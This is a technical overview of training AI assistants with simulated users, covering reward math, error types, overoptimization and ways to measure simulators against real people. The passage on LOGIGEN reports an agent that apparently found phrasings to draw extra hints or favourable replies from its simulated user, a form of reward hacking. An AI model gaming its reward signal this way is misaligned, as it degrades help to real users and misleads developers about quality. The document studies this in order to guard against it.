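# Uncertainty filters and adversarial tests for simulated-user training signals

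## How simulated users train a model, and how their errors spread

A user simulator is a language model that plays the user in a conversation with another model. Developers use simulators to train AI assistants because training requires many conversations, and collecting them from real people is slow and expensive. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, report that one training run took about three days and roughly 100,000 simulated conversations. No people took part, though opening messages were copied from old chat logs.

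The simplest simulator is an ordinary chat model instructed to behave like a user. Some teams instead fine-tune a model on the user's side of real conversations, often from WildChat, a public collection of chats between people and ChatGPT. *MIMESIS* (2026) describes simulators of 4 and 9 billion parameters built specifically as training environments for AI agents. All of these simulators will sometimes imitate users incorrectly. An error during testing gives developers a misleading score, but an error during training alters the assistant's weights and so affects how it behaves with real people.

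### Conversation partner and rater

A simulated user can act as a conversation partner, writing the user's messages, or as a rater, evaluating the assistant's responses. The messages determine which situations the assistant meets, and the ratings determine which behaviour the training strengthens.

Suh and colleagues describe the simulated user in terms of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. The user is the environment's transition function, the rule that takes the conversation so far and the assistant's latest reply and produces the next state. A role-playing chat model makes this rule nearly deterministic because its messages are cooperative, tidy and easy to predict. Real people rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and get annoyed. An assistant trained only with the chat model can finish training with no practice handling an annoyed user, even if its replies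 were rated accurately.

Systems differ in whether the simulator also rates the assistant. In the work of Suh and colleagues, the simulator only converses. Two separate AI judges, language models with a scoring rubric, each give the finished conversation 0 to 10 points, and the mean is the reward. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026) uses one model for both jobs, and it rates each reply from 1 to 5 before writing the next user message. This training run needed less than half the computation of the same run with an external judge, and the two resulting assistants did about equally well on a benchmark of real user requests (41.4% and 41.1% of checklist items satisfied). In *LOGIGEN* (2026), a system for training agents that handle tasks such as bookings and orders, a program rather than a model does the rating, by checking whether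 the database ends up in the right state.

A single error can spread further when the same model both plays the user and scores the answers. Suppose such a simulator mistakes a wrong answer for a right one. It gives the answer a 5 and then continues as a satisfied user would, so the assistant receives a false reward and also misses the complaint a real user would have made. A separate judge might still score the answer correctly.

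### From one conversation to a weight update

Naous and colleagues include a conversation in which the simulated user's goal is to get a browser extension that connects to a web app. The assistant first replies that it has no access to interfaces. The simulated user rates this reply 2, records in a hidden note that the assistant misunderstood the setup, and asks for something different. The next reply leads to an error in a configuration file and gets a 1. The assistant then explains the error and gets a 5, and the simulated user asks for a working example of the file. In their training, the reward for a conversation is its average rating, which here is 2.67.

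One route from that number to the assistant's weights is a reinforcement learning method named group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The assistant plays out several conversations from the same starting point, five in the runs of Suh and colleagues, and the method compares each reward with the others in its group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}$$

If the other four conversations scored 3.00, 3.33, 3.67 and 4.33, the mean of all five is 3.40. The browser conversation then has an advantage $A_i$ of −1.28, and the best one has +1.63. The update makes the assistant's own words more probable in conversations with a positive advantage and less probable in those with a negative one. A clipping rule removes the gain from shifting any word's probability too far in one update, and many teams add a penalty for drifting from the original model.

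If the simulator wrongly gives the browser conversation three 5s, that conversation's advantage rises from −1.28 to +1.58. The conversation with a reward of 3.67, which the simulator rated correctly, falls from +0.46 to −0.28. Because rewards count only relative to the group, the error makes training reinforce a bad conversation and discourage a decent one.

The other route uses preference pairs, which *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) generates with a simulator. For example, when the browser user asks for something different, the assistant drafts two replies. The simulator continues the conversation for a few turns from each draft. A scoring function grades the continuations by adding a measure of task success to an AI judge's engagement score and subtracting a penalty for length. The draft whose continuations score higher on average is labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected".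 This label is a simulated preference, meaning a model's judgement, used in place of a user's, that one response is better than another. In a study with 201 crowd workers, the resulting assistant raised satisfaction by 17.6%.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*, trains on such pairs without computing a reward. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out, the derivation starts from the model that would earn the most reward while staying close to a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the assistant before training:

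$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Here $x$ is the conversation so far, $y$ a response, $r$ the reward, and $\beta$ sets how tightly the reference model holds the assistant. $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for $r$ expresses the reward through the model's own probabilities, and $Z(x)$ cancels when one subtracts the rewards of two responses to the same conversation. The standard Bradley–Terry model turns that difference into a probability that $y_w$ (chosen) beats $y_l$ (rejected), which gives the loss:

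$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

with $\sigma$ the logistic function and $\pi_\theta$ the assistant in training. Each step raises the chosen response relative to the rejected one. If the simulator has the pair the wrong way round, the first step is just as large and points in the opposite direction. Later steps can be worse. The size of the push grows with the model's disagreement with the label, so a false label that contradicts everything the assistant has learned from other pairs gets close to the maximum weight. A plain pair also throws away the margin: scores of 0.51 and 0.50 produce the same training example as 0.9 and 0.1.

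### Random, shared and triggerable errors

Random errors follow no pattern from one judgement to the next, so they largely cancel out across many judgements. If a rater picks the better response 70% of the time and its mistakes are independent, the majority of 25 such ratings is right about 98% of the time. Large datasets average out random errors implicitly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) found that quality still rose with data along the same curve after random noise had changed 33.6% of the labels.

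Averaging many judgements does not remove systematic errors, because those errors recur from one judgement to the next. AI judges tend to favour long answers and answers from models like themselves, and role-playing simulators are too cooperative. If twenty-five raters all favour length, they will agree with one another and make the same mistake. A bias is harmful only if it differs between the responses being compared. GRPO subtracts the group mean and DPO uses only differences between responses, so a rater that scores every response one point too high changes nothing. To guard against one harmful bias, Suh and colleagues assigned the same simulated personality to all five conversations in a group, because an impatient user gives lower scores than an easy-going one to replies of equal quality.

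The assistant can learn to trigger some of a simulated user's errors. A bias towards length is close to this kind of error, since the assistant controls how much it writes. *LOGIGEN* gives the clearest demonstration with a simulated user. It trained two versions of an agent against the same simulator, DeepSeek-V3.2, one with the simulator at a low sampling temperature, which made its messages predictable, and the other with it at a high temperature. The low-temperature agent earned more reward, and sooner. But its retail-task score with GPT-4.1 as the user peaked around step 600 to 700 and then dropped sharply, while its score with the original simulator stayed high. The high-temperature agent eventually overtook the low-temperature one.

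The reward in that experiment came from a database check, so the weak point was the simulated user, DeepSeek-V3.2. *LOGIGEN* argues that the agent found phrasings that drew extra hints or favourable replies from it. The score curves don't show whether this happened or the agent had only grown too used to one model's way of talking. Either problem would hurt real users, and a perfect rater would not have prevented it.

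### Not knowing, and disagreeing

A simulator's judgement can be uncertain for two reasons. The simulator may lack knowledge because its training data held few similar users or conversations, in which case more data would resolve the uncertainty. Or real users may disagree with each other, and more data would only measure their disagreement more precisely.

Participants in the user study by Suh and colleagues gave conflicting reasons for their preferences. One preferred a response because it was slightly longer, while another preferred a different assistant because its responses were "straight to the point". The difference comes partly from the task, which was a letter in the first case and a short blog post in the second. A simulator that was given the task could predict that part. Some disagreement will remain even when the task is identical.

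A simulated preference of 50% could result from either the simulator's missing knowledge or disagreement among users. A preference of 60% is correct if 60 out of 100 users would choose that response, but the training pipeline does damage when it turns that 60% into the single label "chosen", because the assistant then learns to treat everyone like the majority. If the simulator lacks knowledge, it makes sense to withhold the training signal or ask a person. Finding out which kind of user is present makes more sense when users disagree, for instance by training the assistant to ask.

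Confident mistakes escape this scheme altogether. A simulator with a strong and wrong preference for long answers reports no uncertainty of either sort.

### How selection multiplies a rare error

Optimization favours responses with high scores, including those scored too high by mistake. Training at first improves both the measured reward and the real quality. In overoptimization, the measured reward keeps rising past some point while the real quality stalls or falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) studied this using one reward model (a model that gives a response a numerical score) in place of human judgement and weaker ones trained to imitate it. As the assistant moved away from its starting point, its score from the first reward model rose with the square root of the distance and then declined. DPO's inventors left open in 2023 whether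 their method has the same problem, but later work cited by Aouad and colleagues found the same rise and fall.

A common form of selection is best-of-N: draw N responses and keep the one with the highest score. Suppose a simulator wrongly gives the top score to 2% of responses, independently of one another. With 64 samples, the chance that at least one of them carries a false top score is

$$1 - 0.98^{64} \approx 0.73$$

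The chance that at least one response gets a false top score is 8% with four samples, 28% with 16, and over 99% with 256. That response may not be selected, since it may tie with others that deserve the top score. If 10% of responses deserve it and ties are broken at random, the selected response is an error about one time in six. If only 0.5% deserve it, the selected response is an error 64% of the time. Selection therefore does the most damage on hard requests, where good responses are scarce.

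Errors may not be independent, so estimating the damage from an overall error rate also requires knowing how they cluster. Suppose the same 2% average comes entirely from 4% of requests, on which the simulator misjudges half of all responses. A false top score is then almost certain to be available on those requests and unavailable on the rest.

Weight updates also favor high-scoring responses. The DPO formula for the optimal policy $\pi^*$ multiplies each response's starting probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$, where $r$ is the response's score, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Reinforcement learning with the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model has the same optimum. If the erroneous 2% of responses score one point above all others and $\beta$ is 0.25, they make up 53% of the assistant's responses at that optimum.

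Aouad and colleagues derive a limit on how much optimization a given amount of data can support. The achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the distance from the original model (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). Collecting ten times as many comparisons therefore increases the distance the model can safely move by only a fixed amount. Best-of-64 sampling moves it about 3.2 on this scale. Their experiments used reward models, with labels from a model whose judgements were defined as correct, apart from noise added deliberately. A simulator that makes the same mistake in all its judgements would do worse than this limit, because further comparisons would repeat the mistake.

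### Conversations the simulator has never seen

The error rate also changes during training. A simulator learns how users respond to the assistants in its training data. The fine-tuned simulator of Suh and colleagues, for example, learned from chats with GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 from April 2023 to May 2024. The assistant in training differs from these models at the start and changes with every update, so it produces kinds of conversations the logs do not cover. This difference between a model's training data and the inputs it later receives is called distribution shift.

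A simulator's errors compound within a conversation, because each unrealistic user message becomes part of the history from which the simulator writes the next one. They also compound across training. If a strange kind of conversation earns high rewards, the updates steer the assistant back to it, and the simulator is used more and more where it is least reliable. Checking the simulator's accuracy before training covers neither effect. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026), which presents the simulator UserLM-2.0, acknowledges that the simulator was trained and evaluated with a single assistant model and names a wider range of assistants as a next step.

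Suh and colleagues suggest starting simulated conversations from the middle of real ones and running them for only a few turns, so that errors have fewer turns to build up. However, the assistant may then never learn habits whose benefits come late in a conversation, such as asking a clarifying question early. They also propose collecting new conversations between people and the updated assistant and retraining the simulator on them, which brings back some of the cost that simulation was meant to save.

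### What each safeguard could catch

Which safeguards can counter an error depends on its type. The table shows which ones could counter each type, assuming they work as designed.

| Safeguard | Could catch | Would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing the simulator with real people before training | Systematic errors in the situations compared | Errors that appear once the assistant has changed |
| Estimating uncertainty, for example from disagreement among several raters (an ensemble) | Random errors; lack of knowledge | Confident errors that all raters share |
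| Dropping doubtful judgements or sending them to a person | Whatever the uncertainty estimate flags | Whatever it does not flag |
| Lowering uncertain rewards during reinforcement learning | Triggerable errors in unfamiliar territory, where raters disagree | Triggerable errors on which raters agree |
| Attacking the simulator on purpose | Triggerable errors | Weaknesses the attack does not find |
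| A veto model, which removes conversations it judges harmful whatever their rating | Harmful behaviour that the simulated user rewards | Harm the veto model cannot recognise; merely poor answers |
| Testing the assistant on a held-out simulator, one kept out of training | Habits that work only on the training simulator | Errors common to both simulators |
| Testing the assistant with people | Any error that users notice | Rare errors, and harm that users do not perceive |

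Systematic errors are the hardest to detect using models alone. An ensemble, a veto model and a held-out simulator may all have been trained on similar data, and when they share an error, their agreement looks the same as accuracy. Only information from outside these models, such as human judgements or a check against facts, can expose the error.

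## Measuring a simulated user against real people

Suppose a team discards every simulated preference in which the simulator reports less than 80% confidence. Whether this helps depends on how many of the remaining preferences match what real users would choose, and on how many good ones the team discarded. The simulator's output contains neither number, so the team needs a reference set of conversations and ratings from real people to compare with the simulated ones. Without it, the team has no basis for choosing a threshold of 80% over one of 60%.

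### Building a reference set

People and simulators should do the same tasks and answer the same questions. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) did this with τ-bench, a benchmark in which a language model normally plays a customer contacting an airline or a shop. The researchers recruited 451 people to take the simulator's place. Each person received the simulator's instructions, talked to the same agent (GPT-5.2) and filled in a survey about the conversation. The researchers then ran 31 simulators through the same 165 tasks. Only the customer changed, so that is where differences in the results come from.

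Each task also needs several people, because with only one, you can't tell a simulator's error from ordinary differences between people. Zhou and colleagues used three separate groups, each covering all 165 tasks, and compared the groups. Three conversations per task are enough for overall comparisons but provide little information about any single task.

The reference set must stay out of training. Zhou and colleagues did not fine-tune any simulator on their human conversations, and they recommend improving a simulator on one set of conversations and testing it with different users and tasks. The same rule applies to filters, because a threshold chosen for the best agreement on 200 labels will look better on those 200 than on new ones.

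Screening the human data can introduce bias. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5 remove sessions in which participants played their role badly or answered the survey carelessly. They checked its decisions against one author's hand labels for 51 sessions. GPT-5 accepted 36 sessions, of which 34 were sound, but rejected 6 of the 40 sound ones. If a screening model tends to reject blunt or erratic people, the remaining participants will resemble simulators more than actual customers do.

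Another weakness is that the participants were role-playing and had no real order to return. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *PRISM-X* by letting 530 people from 52 countries talk to four models about subjects they chose within broad themes. They also gave GPT-4o each person's profile and ran it through the same experiment, so every participant had a simulated counterpart.

### Behaving like a user and judging like one

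Writing a user's messages and rating the assistant's replies are separate abilities, and a reference set should test them separately.

For behaviour, Zhou and colleagues counted features of the customers' messages in four groups: communication style, how much information they gave and when, how they asked for clarification, and how they reacted to errors. They compared the simulator's value $M$ for each feature with the human value $H$:

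$$\mathrm{Dice} = \frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}\times 100$$

GPT-4o, for example, was polite in 49.0% of its turns, compared with 15.3% for people, which gives a score of 48. Only 1.0% of its turns had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% for people, which gives a score of 7. Each group's score, $D_1$ to $D_4$, is the mean of the scores for its features.

The User-Sim Index combines these four scores with two others:

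$$\mathrm{USI} = \frac{1}{6}\left(D_1+D_2+D_3+D_4+100(1-\mathrm{ECE})+100(1-\mathrm{MAE})\right)$$

ECE is a calibration error, here the average gap between the agent's success rates with simulated and real customers on tasks of similar difficulty. MAE is the mean absolute difference between simulated and human survey answers about the same conversations, on a scale from 0 to 1. Comparing the groups of people with one another gave an index of 92.7, while the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, reached 76.0.

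Most simulators made the agent's job too easy. They volunteered details that people gave only when asked, and they rarely got angry. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people but up to 77.8% with simulators. Zhou and colleagues tried a more realistic prompt on 50 tasks, telling GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, hesitate and push back. It became less polite, as intended, but its rate of uncertain turns rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human rate of 6%, and its overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

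GPT-5.1 also rated the agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher than people did on a three-point scale, though it was slightly stricter about whether the agent had completed the task. Uniform leniency does no harm in GRPO or DPO, but the survey part of the index can't distinguish it from harmful errors. A simulator that gave every conversation the average human rating could score quite well on the survey part while providing no training signal. A more direct test for training is to show people and the simulator the same pairs of responses and count how often they choose the same one.

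The single index also hides simulators that are good at one job and bad at the other. Claude 3 Haiku had the best survey agreement of all 31 simulators (78.3) but the worst match in communication style (22.1). The reverse happened with OSim-8B, a simulator trained on data from 62 public datasets (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *ODYSSIM*). Its reactions to the agent scored 93.2, close to people's 93.5, but its survey agreement was only 70.0 and its calibration error was twice that of DeepSeek-V3.1.

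Among the 27 general-purpose models in the τ-bench study, survey agreement ranged only from 69 to 78, while the score for reactions ranged from 43 to 88. The index therefore ranks simulators largely by their behavior. For a team that needs a rater, survey agreement is a better guide than the index.

Naous and colleagues tested their simulators' ratings separately from their behaviour. The simulators rated each assistant turn in 909 existing conversations between people and assistants, on maths tutoring and document writing, and the average for each conversation was compared with the person's own rating of it. At every model size, the trained simulators' ratings correlated better with people's ratings than those of prompted models did. Training uses the same average as its reward, so the test checks the quantity that training relies on. It would not show whether a simulator had rated the wrong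 turn highly.

In the experiment by Kirk and colleagues, the simulated users recovered the overall ranking of the four models. But on individual judgements, they agreed with people far less consistently than people agreed with themselves, and the position of a response on the screen influenced them more than it influenced people. A developer who only wants to know which model is best can tolerate these errors, because many of them cancel out in the average. They matter more for DPO, which trains on the individual judgements.

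Human ratings can also be wrong about the facts. In the τ-bench study, customers judged the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the benchmark's automatic database check. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the check misses much of what users care about. That is probably part of the reason, and later audits also found faults in the check. But customers can't see the database, so they may leave satisfied with a booking that the agent got wrong. Human ratings are the right reference for satisfaction, but a team also needs to check the facts to measure correctness.

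### The best simulator on one task may be among the worst on another

A simulator can imitate each behaviour well and still show it too often or too rarely. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) measured this for 24 simulators in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*. They took 5,000 coding and 5,000 writing conversations from WildChat, extracted the user's goal from each, and had every simulator pursue the same goals with a new assistant. A language model described the user's behaviour in each conversation, including how the user made requests, gave context and responded to answers. The researchers turned these descriptions into vectors and grouped them into 500 clusters of similar behaviour.

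If $P(c)$ is the share of real conversations in cluster $c$ and $Q(c)$ the share of simulated ones, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_c P(c)\log\frac{P(c)}{Q(c)}$$

If $P$ is the distribution of real people's behaviour and $Q$ is the simulator's, the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q)$ is large when people often do something that the simulator rarely does. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ gives a measure that is large when the simulator often produces behaviour that people rarely show. The Jensen–Shannon divergence combines both kinds of error and is zero when the distributions are identical.

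Two samples of real users differed by 0.028 on coding and 0.020 on writing. The closest simulator on coding, Gemini 3.1 Pro, differed from real users by 0.246 on coding and 0.466 on writing. UserLM-8b was closer on writing, at 0.411, but its training data overlapped with the test conversations. Gemini reproduced some behaviour well on coding tasks, such as rejecting a proposed solution. It did not reproduce users' terse, businesslike messages, and it added thanks, greetings and farewells.

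Part of the gap may arise because the WildChat users talked to ChatGPT, while the simulators talked to Qwen3.5-122B. People complain and correct more when they get worse answers. The comparison between two samples of real users does not include this difference, because both samples come from WildChat. Having people and simulators talk to the same assistant, as in the τ-bench study, avoids this problem.

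The two studies rank some simulators very differently. Gemini 3.1 Pro led on coding in the WildChat study but came 27th of 31 on τ-bench. HumanLM-opinion, a model trained to imitate people's opinions, almost tied with Gemini on coding but came last on τ-bench. These results don't contradict each other, because the studies used different tasks and measures. τ-bench also requires the simulator to follow detailed instructions about an order or a flight, and Zhou and colleagues attribute the specialised simulators' poor results there to trouble following them. A published ranking is a poor substitute for testing a simulator on the kind of conversation that will train the assistant.

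This also limits what one can conclude from *ODYSSIM*, which reports that some of the most heavily assistant-tuned frontier models are among the weakest at behaving like users. Its examples are Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4, with indices of 61.7 and 59.2. The proposed explanation, that training a model to be helpful and agreeable makes it bad at playing an impatient customer, is plausible. But the scores come from the earlier τ-bench study, which has the same lead authors, so they add no independent evidence. DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-5.1 are also assistants, and they were among the best at simulating users. The evidence does show that a model's strength as an assistant does not predict its quality as a simulated user.

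Mixing simulators helps a little. When Mehri and colleagues drew each conversation at random from either Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.4, the gap on coding fell from 0.246 to 0.226. The gain is small partly because many simulators behave alike. In 30% of the comparisons between two simulators, the divergence was below 0.10, much less than the distance from any of them to real users, so agreement between two such simulators is weak evidence that either behaves like real users.

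### Testing realism with a classifier

Another way to test behaviour is to train a classifier to tell real users from simulated ones, then measure its accuracy on conversations not used in training. If it does no better than guessing, the classifier has found no difference. Mehri and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier on their behaviour descriptions, and its accuracy ranged from 90.9% to 99.6%, depending on the simulator.

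*AUTOSIM* (Zerhoudi, Mitrovic and Granitzer, 2026) applies such a test to a simulated user of a conversational search engine. It reports the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the classifier gives a random simulated message a higher "simulated" score than a random real one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. With the simulator's default prompt, the AUC was 0.88. Simulated messages averaged 37.5 words, compared with 12.8 for real ones.

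The same simulator could already rank search systems fairly well. It scored the results of twelve systems, and the researchers compared its ranking with one based on relevance judgements from NIST, the US standards institute. The rank correlation, where 1 means an identical order, was 0.66 on one year's data and 0.91 on the next two. The simulator was less reliable at ranking the six most similar systems, where the correlation fell to 0.33 in the first year, although it was 0.87 in the second.

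Better prompts did not make the behaviour realistic. A prompt that asked for about 12 words and no pleasantries got the length roughly right, but the classifier still recognised the messages, and no prompt lowered its AUC below about 0.85. Fine-tuning a small model on real messages lowered the AUC to 0.45. Fine-tuning also changed what the simulator found. On the harder of two collections, real users' queries found nothing relevant on 86% of turns. On those turns, the default simulator's queries found something relevant 57% of the time, and the fine-tuned simulator's 14%.

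A weak classifier can miss a real difference, so Zerhoudi and colleagues tried a stronger one. It separated the default simulator from real users with an AUC of 0.94, but only 0.51 for the fine-tuned one. They also asked three people to pick out the real user. With the fine-tuned simulator, each was right in only 4 to 11 of 30 trials. Guessing would give about 15, and 4 is far too low to be chance, so at least one person seems to have noticed a consistent difference but mistaken the simulator for the real user. The researchers instead interpret these scores as showing that people could not tell the difference.

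The benchmark's organisers wrote the "real" messages rather than taking them from ordinary search logs, so a simulator that matches them has learned to write like the organisers. A simulator trained to fool one discriminator may still fail to fool another.

### How many labels are enough

Suppose people and a simulator choose the same response in 70% of the pairs in a reference set. The usual 95% margin of error for a share $p$ measured on $n$ independent pairs is

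$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 200 pairs, the margin is about 6 percentage points, so the true agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 64% to 76%. With 2,000 pairs, ten times as many, the margin falls only to about 2 points.

In practice, the margin of error for 200 pairs is often wider because the same person labels several pairs. If 20 people each label 10 pairs, one person's unusual taste affects ten labels. A correlation of 0.1 between labels from the same person widens the margin from 6 to about 9 points.

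Filtering also leaves fewer labelled pairs for testing. If a filter keeps the most confident 30% of judgements, only 60 of the 200 pairs remain. If 85% of those judgements agree with people, the margin of error is again about 9 points. The team would know that the filter probably helps, but not whether the kept judgements are 76% or 94% accurate.

How often a judge agrees with people also depends on how close the pairs are. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) compared an AI judge with human labels on which conversation in each of 100 simulated pairs was more faithful to a real user. The judge matched the human labels on 80.5% of the pairs it had scored one point apart, and on 97.4% of those it had scored at least three points apart. A reference set with too many easy pairs will therefore overstate the judge's accuracy, so it should contain the same proportion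 of close pairs as the training data.

### Compared with how often people agree

If a simulated user agreed with people 70% of the time, that would be excellent on a question where two people agree 72% of the time, but poor where they agree 95% of the time. Every such figure should therefore appear alongside the agreement between people. *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026) reports both, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.484 between an AI judge and human raters, and 0.724 between the human raters. Replacing the judge with a newer model raised the first figure to 0.591, which is 82% of the human figure.

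People's agreement can also vary from question to question within one study. In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026), six people and an AI judge rated each of 200 simulated requests. The judge's scores correlated with the average human score at 0.80 for brevity but only 0.44 for informality. The six people also disagreed far more about informality, so the judge's errors explain only part of the lower correlation.

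A model can agree with people more often than people agree with each other. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) gives an example in which each person labels an item correctly 84% of the time and a model does so 93% of the time. Two people then agree in $0.84^2+0.16^2 \approx 73\%$ of cases, while the model agrees with a person in $0.93\times0.84+0.07\times0.16 \approx 79\%$.

A simulator can also beat the human agreement rate when users differ in taste and nobody is wrong. If 60% of users prefer one response, two random users agree 52% of the time, while a simulator that always picks the majority's choice matches a random user 60% of the time because it ignores the other 40% of users. A team that wants to serve them too should check whether the simulator predicts the 60–40 split, which requires many people to judge each pair of responses.

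### Differences between users and tasks

A simulator can also represent some groups of users badly even when its overall figure looks good. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria complete 18 of τ-bench's retail tasks with GPT-4o as the agent, then compared the agent's success with these people to its success with a simulated user. The average gap was 11.7 percentage points for white American speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent also completed fewer of the second group's tasks, 39.4% against 50.6% for the first.

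Among people aged 18 to 34, the gap was 13.0 points for the Standard American English group and 18.9 for Indian participants. An assistant trained with this simulator would learn from conversations that represent some of its users better than others, and filtering can't add behaviour that the simulator never produces.

The same study found large differences by difficulty. On tasks where the agent had always failed with the simulated user, it succeeded with 30.8% of the American participants. Some of this is probably an artefact of sorting tasks by only five simulated runs, since a task that fails all five may still have a true success rate of 10% or 20%. This sorting can't explain the difference between dialects, because both groups did tasks from the same pool.

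Breaking results down by group or task requires more labels. If 2,000 pairs are split evenly among ten groups, each group has only 200, and its margin of error rises to about 6 points. Seshadri and colleagues had about 40 people in most of their groups and only 22 in the oldest group of African American Vernacular English speakers. A team with a limited budget can decide in advance which groups and tasks matter most and collect extra labels for them. It can then weight each group's results by its share of real use when computing the overall figure.

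## Estimating how uncertain a simulated preference is

A reference set shows how often a simulator is right on average, but a filter needs a confidence score for each judgement that tends to be higher when a real user would have made the same choice. Developers can ask the model for this score, compute it from the model's probabilities, or derive it from disagreement between repeated runs or different models. Researchers have tested these methods mostly on AI judges that assess answers for people in general. The main test on judges that stand in for a particular person dates from 2024.

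### Calibration and ranking

Confidence is well calibrated if, for example, judgements made with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a model is from this. One sorts $n$ judgements into $M$ bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin $B_m$, and weights it by the bin's share of the judgements:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

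Suppose half of a simulator's judgements have 90% confidence and 76% accuracy, and the other half have 70% confidence and 64% accuracy. The gaps are 14 and 6 points, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is $0.5\times14+0.5\times6=10$ points.

Expected calibration error (ECE) depends on the choice of bins. It also depends on how easy the test is, because an overconfident judge looks well calibrated when it is nearly always right. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) asked Qwen 32B for its confidence when comparing pairs of responses. Its ECE was 19 points on pairs with human preference labels but only 3 points on RewardBench, an easier benchmark.

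Improving calibration also doesn't necessarily improve a filter. In the example above, a team could relabel every "90%" as 76% and every "70%" as 64%. The ECE would drop to zero, but a filter that keeps the more confident half would keep the same judgements, and 76% of them would still be right. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, similarly proves that a strictly increasing transformation of a judge's scores never changes which response scores highest.

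A filter depends on confidence scores that rank right judgements above wrong ones. The usual measure of this ranking is again the AUC, here the probability that a random right judgement has higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting half. The simulator in the example has an AUC of 0.57, barely above the 0.5 that random scores would give. A simulator that reports 70% every time and is right 70% of the time has an ECE of zero but an AUC of 0.5, so its confidence can't be used for filtering. One that reports 99% when right and 98% when wrong is badly calibrated, but a threshold of 98.5% would remove every error.

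Calibration matters when training uses the number itself, for instance as a weight or as a 60% label in place of a plain "chosen". A team with a reference set can usually fix poor calibration by relabelling, as in the example, but this won't fix a poor ranking.

### Stated confidence

The simplest method is to prompt the model to state its confidence in the preference. This works with any model, including those available only through an API, and adds a few words to the output. But the stated confidence is itself generated text, so it may not reflect the model's error rate.

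Dong, Hu and Collier (2024), in *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, tested stated confidence on a task close to simulating a user. They gave a model a description of a real person and two responses, and asked which one that person would choose and how certain the model was, from 1 to 100. They used four datasets:

- PRISM contains conversations between chatbots and 1,500 people in 75 countries, with the people's feedback and profiles.
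- OpinionQA contains Americans' answers to survey questions, along with their demographics.
- Empathetic Conversations contains essays that people wrote about upsetting news articles.
- Personal Reddit contains posts labelled with their authors' personal attributes.

On average across the datasets, GPT-4 was right 72.5% of the time, Command R+ 71.0%, Llama 3 70B 70.2% and GPT-3.5 63.8%, where guessing would give 50%. Dong and colleagues then counted a judgement as high-certainty if the model's stated certainty reached a threshold of 80. GPT-4's results were:

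| Dataset | Accuracy, all judgements | Right among high-certainty judgements | Share with high certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal Reddit | 94.6% | 228 of 243 (94%) | 46% |
| PRISM | 72.8% | 108 of 120 (90%) | 12% |
| OpinionQA | 63.5% | 385 of 480 (80%) | 16% |
| Empathetic Conversations | 59.1% | 4 of 4 | 1% |

Filtering by certainty helped on PRISM and OpinionQA, but it discarded more than four-fifths of the judgements. It didn't help on Personal Reddit, where one response explicitly matched the description and the task was closer to reading comprehension.

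A threshold of 80 gave different results for each model. On OpinionQA, Command R+ reached it on only 2 of about 3,000 judgements, while GPT-3.5 reached it on 97% of them and was 57% accurate both above and below it. Llama 3 was in between, with 71% accuracy above the threshold and 57% below it.

Dong and colleagues also tested whether the model's certainty depends on how much it has been told about the person. When they cut the OpinionQA descriptions to religion alone, GPT-4's high-certainty judgements fell from 480 to 10, as they should. On PRISM they fell only from 120 to 92, and 88% of those were still correct. The likely reason, which they also give, is that one of the two responses was often plainly better for any reader. High certainty on PRISM is therefore weak evidence that the model can predict an individual's taste.

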